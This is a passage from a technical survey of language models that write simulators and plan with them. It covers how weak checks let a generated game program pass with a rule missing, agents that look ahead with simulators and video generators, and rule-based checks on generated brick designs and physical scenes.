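Planning with the language model's predictions was worse than acting at random. However, Schwoebel and colleagues point out that when the harness couldn't parse a reply as a state, it treated the action as having changed nothing, which makes a useful action look useless. The score of 0.0 therefore reflects both false predictions and badly formatted ones, which they had not yet separated. They argue that planning with an unreliable model is worse than not planning, whatever the cause of the failures. But if most of the failures were in formatting, a better parser might have changed the result. The planning also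 went only two steps ahead, because three would have taken too long.

The comparison between the program and the hand-written rule has neither problem. A correct program raised the score from 5.0 to 7.5, as much as the true rules did.

### Passing the check with a rule missing

Everything so far depends on the program being correct. The usual evidence is that it passed a check, but some checks are weaker than others. OpenWorld's basic check runs a program and tests whether certain conditions always hold. It accepted every program written by a 3-billion-parameter model, though none handled every case in the rules correctly. Comparing the program's predictions with recorded transitions is stricter, but it covers only what the recordings contain.

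Aguilar Martín looked for a rule that would rarely come up in recordings of random play but often in games between strong players. He took a chess variant that Lehrach and colleagues had invented, played on a 5 × 5 board, and added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if the game reaches 100 moves with both generals alive. Random players usually lose a general by mistake long before that. The tiebreak decided 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5%), but about half of the games between strong planners.

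Aguilar Martín measured how much the missing rule hurts play by pitting a planner without the tiebreak rule against one with the true rules. Counting a draw as half a win, the planner without the tiebreak scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% for a planner when both sides had the true rules. The difference, called the play cost, is 9.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.5 to 11.7.

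Let $r$ be the rule's rarity, the probability that it affects a random game. One random game fails to reveal it with probability $1 - r$. If the check uses $N$ independent random games, all of them miss the rule with probability $(1-r)^N$, and a program without the rule can then pass. The expected harm is

$$\text{harm} = \text{play cost} \times (1-r)^N$$

With $r = 0.025$ and a check of 40 games, this gives

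$$0.091 \times 0.975^{40} = 0.091 \times 0.363 \approx 0.033$$

and with 200 games

$$0.091 \times 0.975^{200} = 0.091 \times 0.0063 \approx 0.0006$$

These are averages over many checks. A longer check makes a faulty program less likely to pass, but one that passes still loses the full 0.091.

Aguilar Martín also ran the whole procedure 20 times, with GPT-5.4-mini writing the code from rules that left out the tiebreak. In ten runs, none of the recorded games was decided by the tiebreak, and nine of those ten programs passed the check. All nine did worse in play, by 0.154 on average, which is more than the missing rule alone would cause, so they probably had other faults. In the other ten runs, at least one recorded game was decided by the tiebreak, and no program passed. When the rulebook was complete, all 20 programs passed, and play was worse by only 0.024 on average.

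The formula also works in reverse, to estimate how often errors could occur when nobody knows which rule is missing. Suppose a finished program makes no error in $N$ fresh random games. If its errors showed up in a share $p$ of random games, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^N$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/N$. After 200 games without an error, one can therefore be 95% confident that errors affect less than 1.5% of random games. This puts no useful limit on how often they affect games between strong players, because a planner looks for advantages and may steer the game into situations that random players never reach.

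Accuracy over the positions a planner visits isn't a reliable guide either. The program without the tiebreak agreed with the true game on at least 98% of the positions in its own search. Its errors were all in a few final positions, which determined who won.

### Why more examples did not recover the rule

If the tiebreak never comes up in the recordings, a program with it and a program without it make identical predictions for every recorded transition. No learner can infer the rule from those recordings alone, so it would need the rulebook or prior knowledge.

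More recordings didn't solve this in Aguilar Martín's tests. He initially gave two GPT-5.4 models between 40 and 200 games and drew fresh games at each revision. The tiebreak is almost certain to appear in 200 games, but all 120 programs lacked it. In another test he supplied 54 real examples of the tiebreak and allowed 12 revisions, and the models still did not write the rule.

The test harness might have caused some of the failures. Aguilar Martín found that it cut error messages off after 200 characters and never showed the correct result. The prompt also included only the first 30 recorded transitions, which can't contain anything that happens at move 100. He corrected the error messages so that they showed, for example, that the true result was a win where the program returned a draw. All 12 programs in this version of the test still lacked the rule. Nine reproduced about 99.9% of the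 transitions and got only the tiebreak wrong.

Giving the larger model 120 artificial positions that demonstrated the tiebreak lowered its program's accuracy to 0.4%. But when the rulebook stated the tiebreak in words, the smaller model immediately coded it correctly. Aguilar Martín concludes that these models translate rules into code but do not infer them. That conclusion is based on one family of models and one hidden rule, and a rule about move 100 is hard to guess.

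Schwoebel and colleagues found a similar gap in the sprint world. Programs written from the rules were right on every test case, but those written from 1,000 recorded transitions alone were right on 43%. Larger models did no better. A coding model with 30 billion parameters reproduced about 90% of the recorded transitions but got only 33% of the test cases right. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute the errors to the data, because random actions rarely build up enough debt to show how it causes bugs. To test this, they started with 108 candidate rules and eliminated those that contradicted an observation. When the agent chose actions that would best separate the remaining candidates, it needed 11.2 transitions on average. When it acted randomly, it needed 14.7 and failed to settle two of the five cases.

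This experiment used an elimination procedure whose list of candidate rules already included the right one, so it doesn't show that a language model would find the rule. A lack of examples can't fully explain the result for Aguilar Martín's tiebreak, because the data included examples of it.

*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes TheoryCoder, another system that collects its own evidence. It plays grid games such as *Baba Is You*, in which the player pushes words around to change the rules. A classical planner first arranges abstract steps such as "move to" or "form the rule 'rock is flag'". A second search then finds the key presses for each step, using a Python model that a language model has written from observed transitions. If a plan fails, the agent explores, and the language model revises the code using the new transitions.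 Each transition is labelled with the abstract step the agent was attempting, which indicates which part of the code is probably wrong. Ahmed and colleagues report that TheoryCoder solves more levels than a language model asked for the moves. They supplied the abstract steps, so the language model had to infer only the lower-level details.

### Checks that caught the error

Checking the program on games between strong players did expose the missing tiebreak, but accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.96%. A 99.9% threshold would have accepted the program, so the check works only if any error is enough to reject it.

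Aguilar Martín shows the advantage of such a check more clearly with Beacon, a small game he built for the purpose. Each player has a secret type, and at every turn only one move is safe, depending on that type. After eight safe moves each, the players guess each other's type from the moves they have seen. Two players moving at random both survive to the guessing round with probability $(1/2)^{16}$, or about once in 65,000 games. Aguilar Martín then planted one error in a correct program, making it infer the wrong type in the guessing round.

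The faulty program passed a check of 2,000 random games with no mismatches, then lost all 1,200 games it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game between competent players produced four mismatches, and the check rejected the program. A search that followed each line of play as deep as possible also found the error, after examining 17 positions. Beacon is an easy case for this search because every unsafe move ends the game and only one line continues, whereas in most games the number of lines grows exponentially with depth.

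These checks need a trusted copy of the game to supply the right answers. In a new environment, an agent has to collect those answers by acting there, and act well enough to reach the situations that matter. Schwoebel and colleagues tested a check that needs no right answers, in which language models wrote several programs simulating the same world and every prediction that differed from the majority's was flagged. Over 30 programs and 900 comparisons, this caught every error and raised no false alarms. But it can't catch a mistake that most of the programs share. For example, all the programs will lack the tiebreak if the rulebook doesn't mention it.

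### When the environment is random

Chance is easy to handle when the probabilities are in the rules. Lehrach and colleagues treat dice and shuffled cards as the moves of an extra player. OpenWorld stores the seed of a random number generator in the state, so the program can produce random arrivals in a queue and still repeat a rollout exactly. But someone has to estimate from data how many customers will come to a café if it raises its prices, because no rulebook contains that number.

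CASSANDRA, a system that Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026) present in *CASSANDRA*, uses code only for the predictable part of an environment. Let $d$ stand for the facts that follow fixed rules, such as the stock after a delivery, and $x$ for those that involve chance, such as the number of customers. The probability of the next state after action $a$ splits into two factors:

$$P(d', x' \mid d, x, a) = P(d' \mid d, x, a)\; P(x' \mid d', d, x, a)$$

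A program written by GPT-4.1-mini supplies the first factor, which is 1 for the values the program computes and 0 for all others. A Bayesian network supplies the second. The network consists of a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it influences, and a probability distribution for each variable given those that point to it. The language model proposes the arrows from a written description of the environment. A search then adds and removes arrows to find a simple diagram that fits the recorded data and that the language model rates as plausible. Small neural networks learn the distributions.

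The arrows matter because random quantities often move together. If a model draws customer satisfaction and customer numbers independently, some of its simulated days will have miserable customers and a full café, and a planner may learn that cleaning is a waste of money. In a simulated coffee shop, Lymperopoulos and colleagues compared the full system with versions that had different diagrams:

| Diagram of the random variables | Average budget after 50 days |
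|---|---|
| Proposed by the language model, then improved by search | 9,951 |
| No arrows, every variable drawn independently | 4,853 |
| Random starting diagram, improved by search without the language model | 1,670 |
| A single chain of variables in random order | 988 |

All four versions predicted the next day about equally well. The chain had a slightly smaller error for the number of customers, yet it made the least money. Prediction accuracy and quality of play also didn't match in the tiebreak experiment, though for a different reason. Here the individual predictions were fine, but their combinations were wrong.

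The third row is a rare direct measurement of what a language model contributes to a simulator, since that version had the same data and the same kind of search. The search ran for only 50 steps from each starting diagram, and a longer one might have needed less help from the language model. All four planners used the true rules for the predictable part, so the test did not evaluate the generated code.

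A harder test used the whole system in a simulated theme park. With CASSANDRA as its model, a planner avoided bankruptcy for 50 days in about 95% of runs, compared with 29% when the variables were drawn independently. The same kind of planner avoided bankruptcy in 27% of runs with WALL-E, a system in which a language model predicts the next state and learned rules check whether the action is allowed. All the planners had about an hour per decision, but WALL-E took about 20 times as long as CASSANDRA per prediction, so its planner could simulate far less. The difference between the two systems therefore reflects speed as well as accuracy.

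CASSANDRA needs someone to specify in advance which variables are random. It also depends on the written description. WorldCoder, a code-writing system that Lymperopoulos and colleagues adapted for comparison, never recovered the park's formula for ride excitement, because the documentation doesn't give it.

### Code for physical scenes

For physical scenes, a language model usually writes a program that sets up objects, materials and forces in an existing physics engine, which then computes the motion step by step. The model seldom writes the laws of motion itself. *PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 200 descriptions, such as a cloth falling over a sphere or raindrops making ripples. The models received the documentation for the engine, Genesis, and had to write the whole program.

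Experts had written 436 assertions about the correct outcomes without seeing any of the programs. One requires that a ball's first rebound reach between 60% and 95% of the height it fell from. A test program reads the objects' positions and speeds from the engine and checks whether each assertion holds. If a program crashes, all its assertions count as failed. Suitable scenes also had conservation checks, which covered only programs that ran. For example, one checks whether total momentum in a collision stays within 5% of its starting value.

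| Who wrote the program | Assertions passed | Conservation checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.8% | 35.3% |
| One fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters | 32.1% | 42.2% |
| Three copies of that model, trained for separate roles | 70.6% | 81.4% |
| Human experts | 98.6% | – |

The general-purpose models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would probably score much higher. The kind of failure is more informative than the scores. Even when Claude's program ran, it broke a conservation law in about two thirds of the checks. The engine applies the laws of motion, so most of these errors presumably came from how the program set up the scene, for example with a wrong mass, an unsuitable time step or a missing boundary.

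In the system with three roles, one copy of the language model writes the program, one repairs crashes, and one adjusts the physical parameters. Without the repairing copy, the system passed 52.8% of the assertions instead of 70.6%. The three-role system scored 67 out of 100 on a combined measure of running code and realistic video, while other models that could revise their own code three times scored at most 41, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. But the repairing copy acts only when a program crashes. The system doesn't test whether a running simulation conserves momentum, although the benchmark shows that a program can measure this automatically.

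### From games to continuous physics

Programs also avoid random slips when they simulate continuous physics. Schwoebel and colleagues confirmed this for a simulated pole on a moving cart, where the cart's position and the pole's angle vary continuously. Their program reproduced the original simulator's output to the last bit, and a planner that used it succeeded in every episode. But the original simulator was itself a program with known equations. A real cart also has friction in its wheels and play in its joints, which no existing set of rules describes.

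The usual check doesn't carry over so easily. In a board game a predicted state either equals the recorded one or it doesn't. A measured height never matches a computed one exactly, so the check has to allow some tolerance, and small errors within the tolerance can add up. The falling ball from the introduction shows how. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, the engine's height is off by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 9.81 \cdot 0.1^2 \approx 0.049 \text{ metres}$$

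in each step, always in the same direction. A check that compares single transitions and allows an error of 5 centimetres would pass this program every time. After ten steps it is half a metre off. For physics, the check therefore has to compare whole rollouts too, and where there are collisions even a few centimetres can decide what happens next, as in Zeng and colleagues' fitted scenes.

The formula for missing rules assumes only that trials are independent, so it applies to physics unchanged. If a gripped object slips in 2.5% of a robot's trials, there is a 36% chance that 40 recorded trials contain no slip, in which case a simulator without slipping would pass. A planner using that simulator to find the fastest way to move the object would then choose accelerations at which a real object slips.

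Physics has one advantage over invented games because engines such as MuJoCo already contain the general laws. A language model therefore has far fewer rules to write, and fewer that it could leave out. It still has to get the objects and their properties right, and in a real scene these usually need to be fitted to observations.

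## Letting an agent look ahead in a simulator before it acts

In the board-game experiments, a search algorithm decided which moves to simulate and compared the results. A language model can do this job itself. Suppose a robot has to push a carton into line with two others without toppling it. The agent works in a loop:

1. The language model proposes an action, such as a push near the top of the carton.
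2. A simulator predicts the outcome, and the harness adds the prediction to the prompt.
3. The language model reads the prediction. If the carton topples, it proposes a lower push and returns to step 2.
4. When a prediction looks good enough, the robot acts.

Even with a perfect simulator, the agent can fail by not simulating at all, by proposing only bad actions or by misreading the result.

### Exact copies and video generators

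If the environment is a program, such as a computer game, the harness can copy its current state, try an action in the copy and throw the copy away. The prediction is then exact, apart from chance events. The harness can't copy a physical environment, such as a kitchen, but it can use a physics engine loaded with a reconstruction of the scene. It can also use a video generator, a network that takes a picture and a description of an action and produces a video of what might happen next.

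A video generator learns which images tend to follow which and produces a likely-looking continuation, without solving equations of motion. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 works, lists the typical errors: objects vanish, rooms slowly change shape, and collisions go wrong. In an example from *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the generator Wan2.2 produces a plausible-looking video of a tennis ball hitting a rubber duck, but the duck doesn't move.

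Video also makes the result harder to interpret. A physics engine can output the duck's speed as a number. Of the 163 learned simulators that Wang and colleagues checked, only 6 let a user query an object's state or physical parameters during a run. With the rest, the language model has to infer what happened from the images.

### Nine models with an optional simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents benefit from having the option to use a simulator. At each step, the agent chose an action and whether to carry it out or only simulate it. A simulated action left the real environment unchanged, and its outcome was added to the agent's record alongside the real ones.

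There were three modes of access to the simulator. In the first, the agent had no information about the simulator and couldn't use it. In the second, it could use the simulator but didn't have to, and in the third, it had to simulate each action before taking it.

The four interactive tasks were crossing a frozen lake on a grid without falling in, finding a place in a household scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. For these, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. The agents also answered four sets of questions about pictures, mostly about spatial relations, using the video generator Wan2.1 as the simulator. Qian and colleagues tested the third mode only on the interactive tasks.

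| Model | Interactive tasks solved, no simulator | Interactive tasks solved, optional simulator | Interactive runs with a simulation | Picture questions with a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 22% | 27% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 43% | 61% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% | 36.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% | 36.4% |
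| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20% | 20% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40% | 34% | 53% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37% | 33% | 22% | 1.2% |

On the interactive tasks, six of the nine models did worse when they could use the simulator. In their abstract, Qian and colleagues report a decline of up to 5%, but their detailed results include an 8-point drop for Llama 4 Maverick, which used the simulator in almost every run.

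The two GPT-5 models were the exception, with average gains of one and two points. GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, but dropped from 74% to 71% at finding places. The percentages imply 64 runs of each grid puzzle, so its gains there amount to about eight and five runs. Its overall gain of one point could easily be due to chance.

On the picture questions, no model's average accuracy changed by more than one point. This is weak evidence about the value of the videos, because five of the nine models requested one for fewer than 1% of the questions. GPT-5 never requested a video, yet its scores on the four sets changed by a point each, which gives a rough idea of the random variation. The two Llama models requested videos for more than a third of the questions and gained nothing on average.

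### What an exact copy rules out

In the interactive tasks, the copy behaved exactly like the environment, so inaccurate predictions can't explain the failures. The agents must have gone wrong in what they chose to simulate, how they read the results, or what they did next.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify the cases in which simulation had changed the outcome. In the interactive tasks, simulation hurt more often than it helped. Agents often kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15% of the predictions. Runs with more simulations also tended to succeed less often, although this may be partly because agents simulate more when a task is hard. When agents had to simulate every action, average success fell on all four tasks, and by more than with optional access. These failures resemble the ones in PhysMent,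 where models had an accurate engine but ran poor experiments.

Some of the decline may come from the design of the test. In the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, simulated and real actions count towards the same step limit, so an agent that has to simulate each action first gets only half as many real actions. Optional access also adds instructions and examples to the prompt, which may distract a model even if it never simulates. Either effect could hurt an agent that read every prediction correctly, and the experiment doesn't separate them from misuse of the simulator. But neither effect depends on the simulator's accuracy, so the results still show that an accurate simulator isn't enough.

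A video generator can also mislead an agent by producing a convincing video of a wrong guess, since it draws whatever the request describes. Agents often used it to confirm a guess they had already made. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should instead simulate several competing guesses and check which best matches what it can see.

Their study included no Claude or Gemini models, and its newest model, GPT-5, is from 2025.

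### SIMPACT: simulating every proposal

The harness in *SIMPACT* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) simulates every plan before the robot moves, so the agent doesn't have to decide when to simulate. The system starts from a single colour picture with depth measurements. Vision tools outline the objects and reconstruct their shapes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chooses a physics engine and estimates properties such as mass and friction.

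Gemini then proposes ten plans made of simple commands such as "push", "lift" and "grasp", each with distances or angles. The harness simulates all ten and returns pictures, positions and orientations from each run. Gemini uses these results to write a better plan, and the harness simulates it, for up to three rounds. In one run of the carton task, the first plans pushed the carton too far, didn't push it far enough, or toppled it. The revised plan worked both in the simulator and on the real table.

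Liu and colleagues tested the system on seven real tasks, with ten trials each. The tasks included stacking bowls, leaning a box upright against another, forming a rope into a U shape and sweeping coffee beans into a box. They compared it with three existing robot systems and with versions of their own system that each lacked one part. The averages here are calculated from their results for each task.

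| System | Average success | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71% | 40–90% |
| Best of the first ten simulated plans, no revision | 46% | 20–80% |
| Gemini proposes and judges plans without simulation | 14% | 0–30% |
| Random plans in place of Gemini's, five times as many | 4% | 0–20% |
| VoxPoser (vision-language model with a 3D map of where to move) | 6% | 0–20% |
| MOKA (vision-language model that marks contact points) | 4% | 0–20% |
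| π0.5 (network trained on robot recordings) | 0% | 0% |

The comparison with the version without simulation is the most informative, because both versions used the same language model and commands. A longer prompt probably doesn't explain the difference. When Liu and colleagues doubled the number of initial plans to 20, which added even more text and pictures to the prompt, success at stacking bowls fell from 60% to 20%.

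Gemini's proposals mattered as much as the simulator. When random sampling and the cross-entropy method produced the plans and Gemini only judged the results, the system failed on every task because Gemini had almost nothing useful to choose from. Liu and colleagues point out that the same method had worked elsewhere on picking up and placing objects, where a random start more easily comes close to a solution.

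Compulsory simulation helped SIMPACT but hurt the performance of Qian and colleagues' agents. The tasks and models differed, but the loop's design probably also contributed. SIMPACT always compares several plans, its simulations don't use up real actions, and the limit on revisions keeps Gemini from replanning forever.

To check the simulator, Liu and colleagues ran 100 plans from five of the tasks both in simulation and on the robot. The result, success or failure, was the same in 89 cases. In the other 11, the plan succeeded in simulation but failed on the robot. A planner tends to select plans that the simulator overestimates in this way. Most of the errors came from leaning the box and shaping dough, which depend heavily on accurately simulated contact.

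The whole procedure takes about six and a half minutes. The robot then normally carries out its plan without checking the scene again, so an early error can ruin the remaining steps.

### Scoring video generators by task success

Realistic video can be useless to an agent, so some benchmarks now measure whether the agent succeeds. *WorldArena* (2026) scores the quality of generated videos on 16 measures and separately tests how useful the generators are for three robot tasks. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses task success as its main measure. An agent proposes several plans, and a video generator shows where each would lead. The agent then carries out the best plan, or only its first part, and plans again from what it sees. All four tasks take place in simulated environments.

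| Task | Vision-language model alone | With the best video generator |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Reach the place shown in a picture | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answer questions after exploring a building (score out of 100) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Move objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The last column overstates how much a typical generator helps, because it reports the best of many generators for each task. But every generator improved on the model alone in the first two tasks. Those tasks mainly require the generator to show a still room from a new position. When the agent has to move objects, the generator must predict contact, and none of the five generators helped without further training. After training on robot demonstrations, the best result was 46.5%, only four more successes in 200 runs than the model alone.

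The same trained generator raised the success rate of a different robot controller, which had no language model, from 24.0% to 44.7%, so either its predictions or the step that scored them must have helped the controller move objects. The vision-language model already succeeded 44.5% of the time and had less room to improve.

A video's visual quality was a poor guide to its usefulness. The agent's success was more closely related to how well the generated view matched the true view after the requested movement. Training a generator on recorded actions and their results improved this match. With one generator, Wan2.1, this training raised the agent's success rate at identifying objects from 58.3% to 62.6%.

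More simulation also helped. With another generator, success at identifying objects rose from 53.4% to 61.0% when Zhang and colleagues increased the average number of simulations per run from 3 to 11. Qian and colleagues had found the opposite trend, but their agents chose how often to simulate, so a high number could be a sign of confusion.

Imagined pictures can still make answers worse. *FlowBench* (November 2026) tested a model that can answer questions about a scene and generate pictures of it. The model scored 50.7% when it answered from a picture it had generated of a movement's outcome, and 55.7% when it answered directly. A version trained for direct answers reached 73.1%. In one case, the generated picture left out the dot marking the object, so the model could no longer tell which object the question was about. *Representing the Unseen* (2026) reports that even accurate imagined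 views don't guarantee good reasoning about indoor scenes, and that other ways of representing the unseen space can help.

### WorldMind: training a model to use its simulator

*WorldMind* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) answers questions such as which direction an object would be in when viewed from the other side of a room. The vision-language model, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, chooses a camera movement. A video-type network then computes the new view and passes its internal activations to the language model instead of turning them into an image. A small additional network translates between the two.

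Qwen3-VL first learned to use the simulator from 10,000 worked examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol. It then practised on 5,000 questions by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each simulation step:

$$r = c_{\text{action}} \times c_{\text{state}} \times \Delta V$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the change in the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. The factor $c_{\text{action}}$ measures whether the camera movement matched the view called for in the model's output, and $c_{\text{state}}$ measures how closely the simulated view resembled the true one. Because the factors multiply, a step receives little reward if a false view makes the model more confident. Each use of the simulator also carries a small penalty.

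| Test | Qwen3-VL without training | Best system that simulates pictures | WorldMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 57.4% | 66.6% | 71.1% |
| MMSI-Bench (questions about several pictures) | 29.4% | 37.3% | 43.4% |
| MindCube (scenes from a few viewpoints) | 40.9% | 46.8% | 59.2% |

Training and simulation both contribute to the difference between the first and last columns. Cambrian-S, which was trained for spatial questions but has no simulator, scored 67.5% on VSI-Bench, 3.6 points below WorldMind, but it trailed WorldMind by 17 and 22 points on the other two tests.

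A smaller experiment compared ways of using extra computation. Letting the model write more text changed its scores by between −1.5 and +0.3 points. Simulated pictures added 5.9 points on average, and passing on activations instead of pictures added another 1.5, so most of the gain came with the simulated views. However, these gains were measured against the untrained model, so this experiment doesn't fully separate simulation from training either. In a preliminary test, fine-tuning Qwen3-VL on ordinary pictures barely changed its results on three of four kinds of VSI-Bench question and added about 4 points on the fourth, route planning. WorldMind gained 23 points on route planning, which suggests that training alone explains only a small part of the improvement.

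Training can also teach an agent when to simulate. *WM-R1* (2026) describes agents that operate graphical interfaces and learn by reinforcement learning to call a simulator. Early in training they called it about four times per task, often to check obvious actions. Later they called it about 1.8 times, mainly when they were uncertain or a mistake would be serious, and their rewards rose. This shows that the habits Qian and colleagues observed in untrained agents can change. It doesn't show how much the simulator contributed to the higher rewards, because the agents were also getting better at the tasks.

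### Putting the language model inside the simulator

A language model can also help the simulator make its predictions. PhiZero and PAN 2, both from 2026, split the work between a language model that decides what happens and a video generator that draws it:

$$P(\text{video}, z \mid \text{picture}, \text{action}) = P(z \mid \text{picture}, \text{action}) \; P(\text{video} \mid \text{picture}, z)$$

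The intermediate description $z$ takes a different form in each system. In PhiZero, $z$ is a sequence of 256 symbols representing four seconds of video. The symbols come from a vocabulary of about 25,000 that a network learned by compressing and reconstructing videos, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL predicts them. On the Physics-IQ Verified test, PhiZero scored 41.2, while Wan2.2, the video generator it builds on, scored 21.2, or 26.6 with improved prompts. PhiZero had also trained on millions of additional clips, some of them from simulators, and without the simulated clips it scored 37.7. These scores measure how well the videos match reality. Shang and colleagues did not test whether an agent makes better decisions using these videos.

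*PAN 2* (Chen, Deng et al., 2026) uses ordinary text for $z$. The language model Kimi K3 writes a timed description of events, actions and camera movements, and a video generator with 29 billion parameters fills in the details. For a surfer on a wave, Kimi K3 specifies when the surfer stands up and which way they turn, and the generator produces the motion of the water and the body.

Chen and colleagues tested PAN 2 on 100 plans for everyday chores, with 4.6 steps on average. It showed 75.1% of the steps correctly and completed every step in 34.0% of its videos. This was the best result among six systems, the weakest of which completed 4.0%. By the error-decay formula, 75.1% accuracy per step would give about 27%, so the errors were somewhat concentrated in certain videos. The five competitors also had language models that rewrote their prompts, so this comparison doesn't measure what a language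 model adds. A separate experiment with PAN 2's own generator does:

| Work done by Kimi K3 | Single-action checks passed | Steps correct | Whole plans correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the generator receives the instruction directly | 45.1% | 8.7% | 0% |
| Rewrites the instruction in the usual format | 78.2% | 70.7% | 27.8% |
| Also reasons about what will happen | 84.5% | 75.1% | 34.0% |

Most of the gain came from the format. The generator had trained only on descriptions in this format, so a bare instruction was unfamiliar input. The first row therefore probably exaggerates the value of a language model. Reasoning about the outcome added 4 to 6 points.

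A more serious gap for an agent that looks ahead is that every plan in the test was supposed to succeed, so a simulator that showed every plan succeeding would do well. An agent needs a simulator that also shows when a plan will fail, and Chen and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

They do describe one agent that had to discover a hidden obstacle. A ball sat in a tube with a removable blue cap and a red cap that was glued shut. Only the text description given to the simulator included the glue. The agent, also built on Kimi K3, tried to pull off the red cap and then to twist it. It misread the second video, concluded that the cap was off, and kept trying to get the ball out at that end. On the sixth attempt it removed the blue cap. A 2026 model thus made the same kind of mistake that Qian and colleagues found in older models.

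In another demonstration, an agent cooked pasta in a simulated kitchen over 19 actions and nearly five minutes of video. A text memory kept track of the objects, so the pot and the colander stayed where the agent had found them. But the generator received only the last frame of each clip, and the stove changed from two burners to four. Chen and colleagues did not test whether practice in the simulated kitchen improves decisions in a real one.

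## Checking and limiting outputs with physical rules

The stove in PAN 2's simulated kitchen changed from two burners to four. A program could have caught this error with a single rule, that the number of burners never changes. Such a rule excludes some possible outcomes but, unlike a simulator, doesn't predict what happens next.

A program can apply a rule to a language model's output in three ways. It can reject an output that breaks the rule and request another, move the output to the nearest one that satisfies the rule (projection), or limit an action as a machine carries it out. These rules can be changed without retraining, unlike a law built into a network's architecture, and they apply to every output, unlike an acceptance check on a generated simulator. If the program tests the rules correctly, the listed rules will hold, but the answer can still be false or the action a poor choice.

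### Rejecting bricks that don't fit

Pun, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text*, trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on more than 47,000 stable toy-brick designs. Their system, BrickGPT, turns a written description into a list of bricks, each with a size and a position in a 20 × 20 × 20 grid. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes one brick. A program checks that this type of brick exists, lies inside the grid and doesn't overlap another brick. If the brick fails, the model tries again.
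2. When the design is complete, an optimizer looks for forces between the bricks that would keep every brick at rest.
3. If it finds none, the program removes the first unstable brick and all later ones, and the model continues from there. This is a rollback, and the system allows up to 100 of them.

A brick $i$ is at rest if the forces $F_i^j$ on it cancel and so do their turning effects, where $L_i^j$ is the lever arm of each force:

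$$\sum_j F_i^j = 0, \qquad \sum_j L_i^j \times F_i^j = 0$$

The friction at each connection must also stay below a measured limit of 0.98 newtons. The system checks this only at the end because many designs that are stable when finished can't stand when half-built.

Pun and colleagues tested three versions on 250 descriptions:

| Version | Every brick valid | Whole design stable | Match with the description |
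|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 37.2% | 12.8% | 0.329 |
| Brick check only | 100% | 24.0% | 0.322 |
| Brick check and rollback | 100% | 98.8% | 0.324 |

Checking individual bricks made every design valid but left three quarters of them unstable. For this reason, *BrickAnything* (2026) combines the same two kinds of check. Checking hardly changed how well the designs matched their descriptions, as scored by a neural network from a picture of each design. This comparison is rough because Pun and colleagues scored only valid designs, so the score without checking covers just 93 of the 250, perhaps the easier ones.

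Rejection takes time because each failed design must be replaced with a new one. If a share $p$ of proposals passes and attempts are independent, finding one that passes takes $1/p$ attempts on average. At a 12.8% pass rate, that would be about eight complete designs. Rollback takes less time because it keeps the sound part of a design, and a typical BrickGPT design needed two rollbacks and 41 seconds. *Rollback-Free Stable Brick Structures Generation* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports much longer times in a test with three-dimensional shapes as targets, averaging 895 seconds per design with the checks and 33 without. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided collisions in only 2% of its designs, so rejection alone would need about 50 attempts. Xu and colleagues' own model, trained with rewards for obeying the rules, avoided collisions in 99% of designs without any checks and took 58 seconds. However,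 training doesn't guarantee that a design will obey every rule, and only 49% of the model's designs were fully connected.

Some rules are harder to check than whether two bricks overlap. Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models*, had language models write programs that predict how rubber, skin and brain tissue respond to stretching. Each program had to satisfy nine constraints. For example, rotating a sample must not change its stored energy. A second language model inspected the code and sent back any program in which it found a violation. This check raised the share of accepted programs that passed a set of numerical tests from 90% to 95% with Claude Opus 4.7 and from 47% to 60% with Kimi K2.5.

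40% of the programs that Kimi's inspector approved still failed the numerical tests. If those tests had served as the filter, every accepted program would have passed them by definition. Tacke and colleagues kept the tests separate from the inspector in their main experiment to measure the language models' own understanding. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a program obeys the physical rules, because most of the tests try only a finite sample of deformations.

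### Leaving the positions to a solver

A system can have a program choose the numbers instead of rejecting bad ones from a language model. *PhyScensis* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this to arrange objects on tables and shelves. The language model, o4-mini, names the objects and writes relations between them, such as "the fork is left of the plate" or "the cup stands on the notebook".

A solver then adjusts distances and angles until no outlines overlap and everything is on the table. For a stacked object, it searches a grid for places where the object fits and its centre of mass lies above its support. A physics engine lets the objects settle, and any that move far count as failures. The harness reports what went wrong and where there is still space, and the language model revises its relations. With these reports, the model needed 1.04 retries on average, compared with 1.69 when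 it was told only that an attempt had failed.

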